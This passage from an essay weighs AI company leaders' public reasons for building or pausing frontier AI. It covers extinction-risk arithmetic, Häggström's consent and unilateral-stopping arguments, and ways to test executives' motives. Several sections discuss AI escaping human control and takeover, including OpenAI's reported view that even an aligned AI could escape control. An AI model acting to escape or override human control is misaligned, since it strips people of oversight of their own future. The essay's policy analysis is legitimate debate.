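In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that developers can change the odds and, with the right choices, make the risks "very small". This is a fair objection to models that compare launching now with never launching, but the timing models already let the risk fall. Someone must still decide when it has fallen far enough, and "very small" doesn't specify a threshold. With eight billion people alive, even a 1 per cent risk of extinction amounts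 to 80 million expected deaths.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, doubts that a year or two would be enough and argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. To cut the risk from 20 per cent to 1 per cent in two years, researchers would have to remove 78 per cent of the remaining risk each year. If they removed 10 per cent of it each year, it would take them 28 years.

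Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the race. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has benefits, and because he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, and could agree entirely about whose lives matter.

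### Being there to see it

When Elon Musk launched the chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he said superhuman AI would most likely be good for humanity. But Fortune (2025) reported that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (also quoted in Scientific American, 2025). Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, notes that Musk had signed an open letter two years earlier calling for a six-month pause.

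The remark would be purely selfish if Musk meant it as a reason to build AI. If AI is going to kill everyone, having it happen during his lifetime lets him watch, but it also takes decades of life from billions of people. He may instead have been consoling himself about something he thought he couldn't prevent, as people usually do, rather than defending his company's work. His estimate of the odds is vague, since an outcome that is "most likely" good could still have a 40 per cent chance of being bad.

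### Keeping people in charge

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, say that AI should give people more power over their lives and leave humanity in control of its own future. They give this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses human intelligence. None of the models measures such power or control. In a post that NDTV Profit quotes in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that he loved technological acceleration, "but I love people more".

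According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI thinks that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals exactly match ours, could escape human control. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. This is a collectivist reason, but it differs from the total view and from the wish for humanity to survive. A utilitarian might welcome an AI outside human control if it made everyone happy.

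That commitment leaves room for a large risk, even though it sounds absolute. Suppose an AI took control and gave everyone 1,400 good years. Someone who would still prefer 40 years with humans in charge must value human control at 1,360 years of life or more. If they valued humanity's survival and control at exactly that much, and a failed launch would kill everyone, they would accept a risk of up to 49 per cent in the now-or-never model. We can't tell how cautious OpenAI means to be without knowing what chance of losing control it regards as giving control up.

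In September, Altman named two ways AI could go very badly, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Humans could lose control of the future to AI, or a single person or company could gain too much power. In the second case, only a few humans would be in control.

Other leaders have said less about their reasons. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal. Their support doesn't reveal their reasons, because a person who cared only about their own lifespan could also support a slower pace. President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. Both treat the nation as the group that matters. But national advantage gives a country a reason to hurry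 only if it expects to survive after winning the race.

### Asking permission

In his September essay, Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström demands much more in his criticism of Bostrom and Amodei, arguing that nobody may launch superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He recognises that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, and thinks that might go too far.

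He expects that most people would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life, but he cites no survey. He also considers the reply that people are confused about what they want and would come to agree with Bostrom's calculation. He says that acting on that reply would be paternalism, which he rejects when pursuing longer lives may mean a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies.

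His demand for consent doesn't depend on that prediction being right. But a vote doesn't guarantee caution. In the eight-person example, a majority would approve any risk below 55 per cent. Future people can't vote at all, so consent protects them only as far as living voters care about them, as Häggström says he does.

He also criticizes Bostrom for publishing the analysis of living people's interests first and leaving the impersonal analysis for a later date that may never come. He fears that politicians and executives will treat the first half as advice. This is a reasonable worry about how people will use the paper, but it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong.

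Other campaigners want public consent as well as safety. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and under control, and there was strong public support for developing it. Either scientists or the public could therefore keep the ban in place without the other's agreement.

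### Stopping alone

Häggström compares the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's September proposal as slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. If AI needs six more generations to escape human control, a 14-day wait for each adds only 84 days. He says he would normally be delighted by three extra months of life, but that Anthropic could also choose to abandon the project.

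He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever their competitors do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

Whether it would help for one developer to stop depends on what its rivals would do. Suppose that Anthropic would build superintelligence at a 20 per cent risk of extinction, but that if it stopped, a rival would build it a year later at a 21 per cent risk. Stopping would give each living person at most one more year before the launch, but the extra risk would take away 14 expected years of life. On the total view, the case against stopping is even stronger, because a year's delay hardly matters compared with an extra percentage point of extinction risk.

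But if superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone no matter who builds it, the rival adds no danger and the extra year is pure gain. Stopping would also be worthwhile if it persuaded governments or other companies to stop, which is why the campaign includes raising awareness. So a person could accept Häggström's principle about someone on course to destroy the world and still deny that Anthropic is in that position.

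Amodei argues for taking part in AI development because he thinks Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. If Anthropic's influence reduced the overall risk by more than the faster pace increased it, both a person-affecting view and the total view could favour building.

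### Profit, rivalry and convenient beliefs

Even if the statements above are sincere, they may not explain what the companies do. Amodei says that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Quartz notes that he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in his January essay. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than money does.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, on the technology blog Tech Trenches, suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay was good publicity. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before announcing the delay, after raising $81.3 billion in what UA.News calls the largest share offering in history. Its prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, but as a risk to investors. The company's products kept coming out on schedule, and nobody outside it can check when it originally planned to start training.

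The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches acknowledges that this may have had little to do with the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. It also accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Other decisions set the companies back more. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead. OpenAI also stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September while it worked on safety and security, and NDTV Profit reports that the company called this a "real competitive cost". If these accounts are accurate, neither company was simply trying to get ahead as fast as possible. But a serious accident could ruin a company, so even one that cared only about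 profit would sometimes pause to prevent one.

Low estimates of risk could also explain much of this behaviour without any unusual moral view. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make AI safe, because no other belief would justify Anthropic's strategy. If so, the strategy may have partly shaped his estimate of the risk. An executive who has spent a decade building AI has strong motives to think it can go well, and may not notice how those motives affect the estimate.

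None of the public statements above defends risking human extinction to create a vast population of happy AIs, the concern raised in AI Frontiers, or expresses the attitude in Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing answers. The statements are closer to Barnett's argument that living people should come first. This isn't strong evidence that AI executives lack stranger motives, because an executive who had them would have good reason not to say so.

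### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives some idea of how much competition matters. Amodei presumably applies the same morals and the same estimate of risk to both, yet he wants a wait at least four times as long when every company must observe it. Competition is the obvious reason, but not necessarily a selfish one. Waiting alone adds less safety if competitors carry on, so even someone indifferent to profit might wait longer when others do too.

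A law that bound every company would better test whether competition is what keeps them from slowing down. If a company supported the law even when it stood to lose its lead, that would show that it had wanted to slow down and that competition had prevented it. Lobbying for exemptions, or waiting no longer than the law required when its own tests showed serious danger, would need another explanation, such as profit, ambition or a belief that the danger was slight.

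If executives privately wrote down their estimates of the risk before each decision, the records would help to show whether they acted because they thought the risk was low or for one of the other reasons. If an executive thought the risk was one in a million, haste would be easy to understand on a person-affecting view. If the same executive had written 20 per cent, we would have to ask what they thought could justify the haste. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Those evaluators might be able to see such records, although their main task is to check safety practices.

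To find out whether concern for future people influences a decision, we would need a case where delay leaves people now alive worse off overall but still makes extinction less likely. In the table above, one such case would be a six-week delay that reduced the risk by one in 10,000. The delay would be justified on the total view, but not if we counted only the years of people now alive. But no company can measure its risk that finely, so its public conduct is unlikely to show whether concern for future people influences its decisions.

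Anthropic's January 2027 deadline may be a more practical test of its priorities. Amodei has said the company will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by then. Extending it while a rival was pulling ahead would be a far greater sacrifice than the first six weeks were, and harder to explain as publicity.
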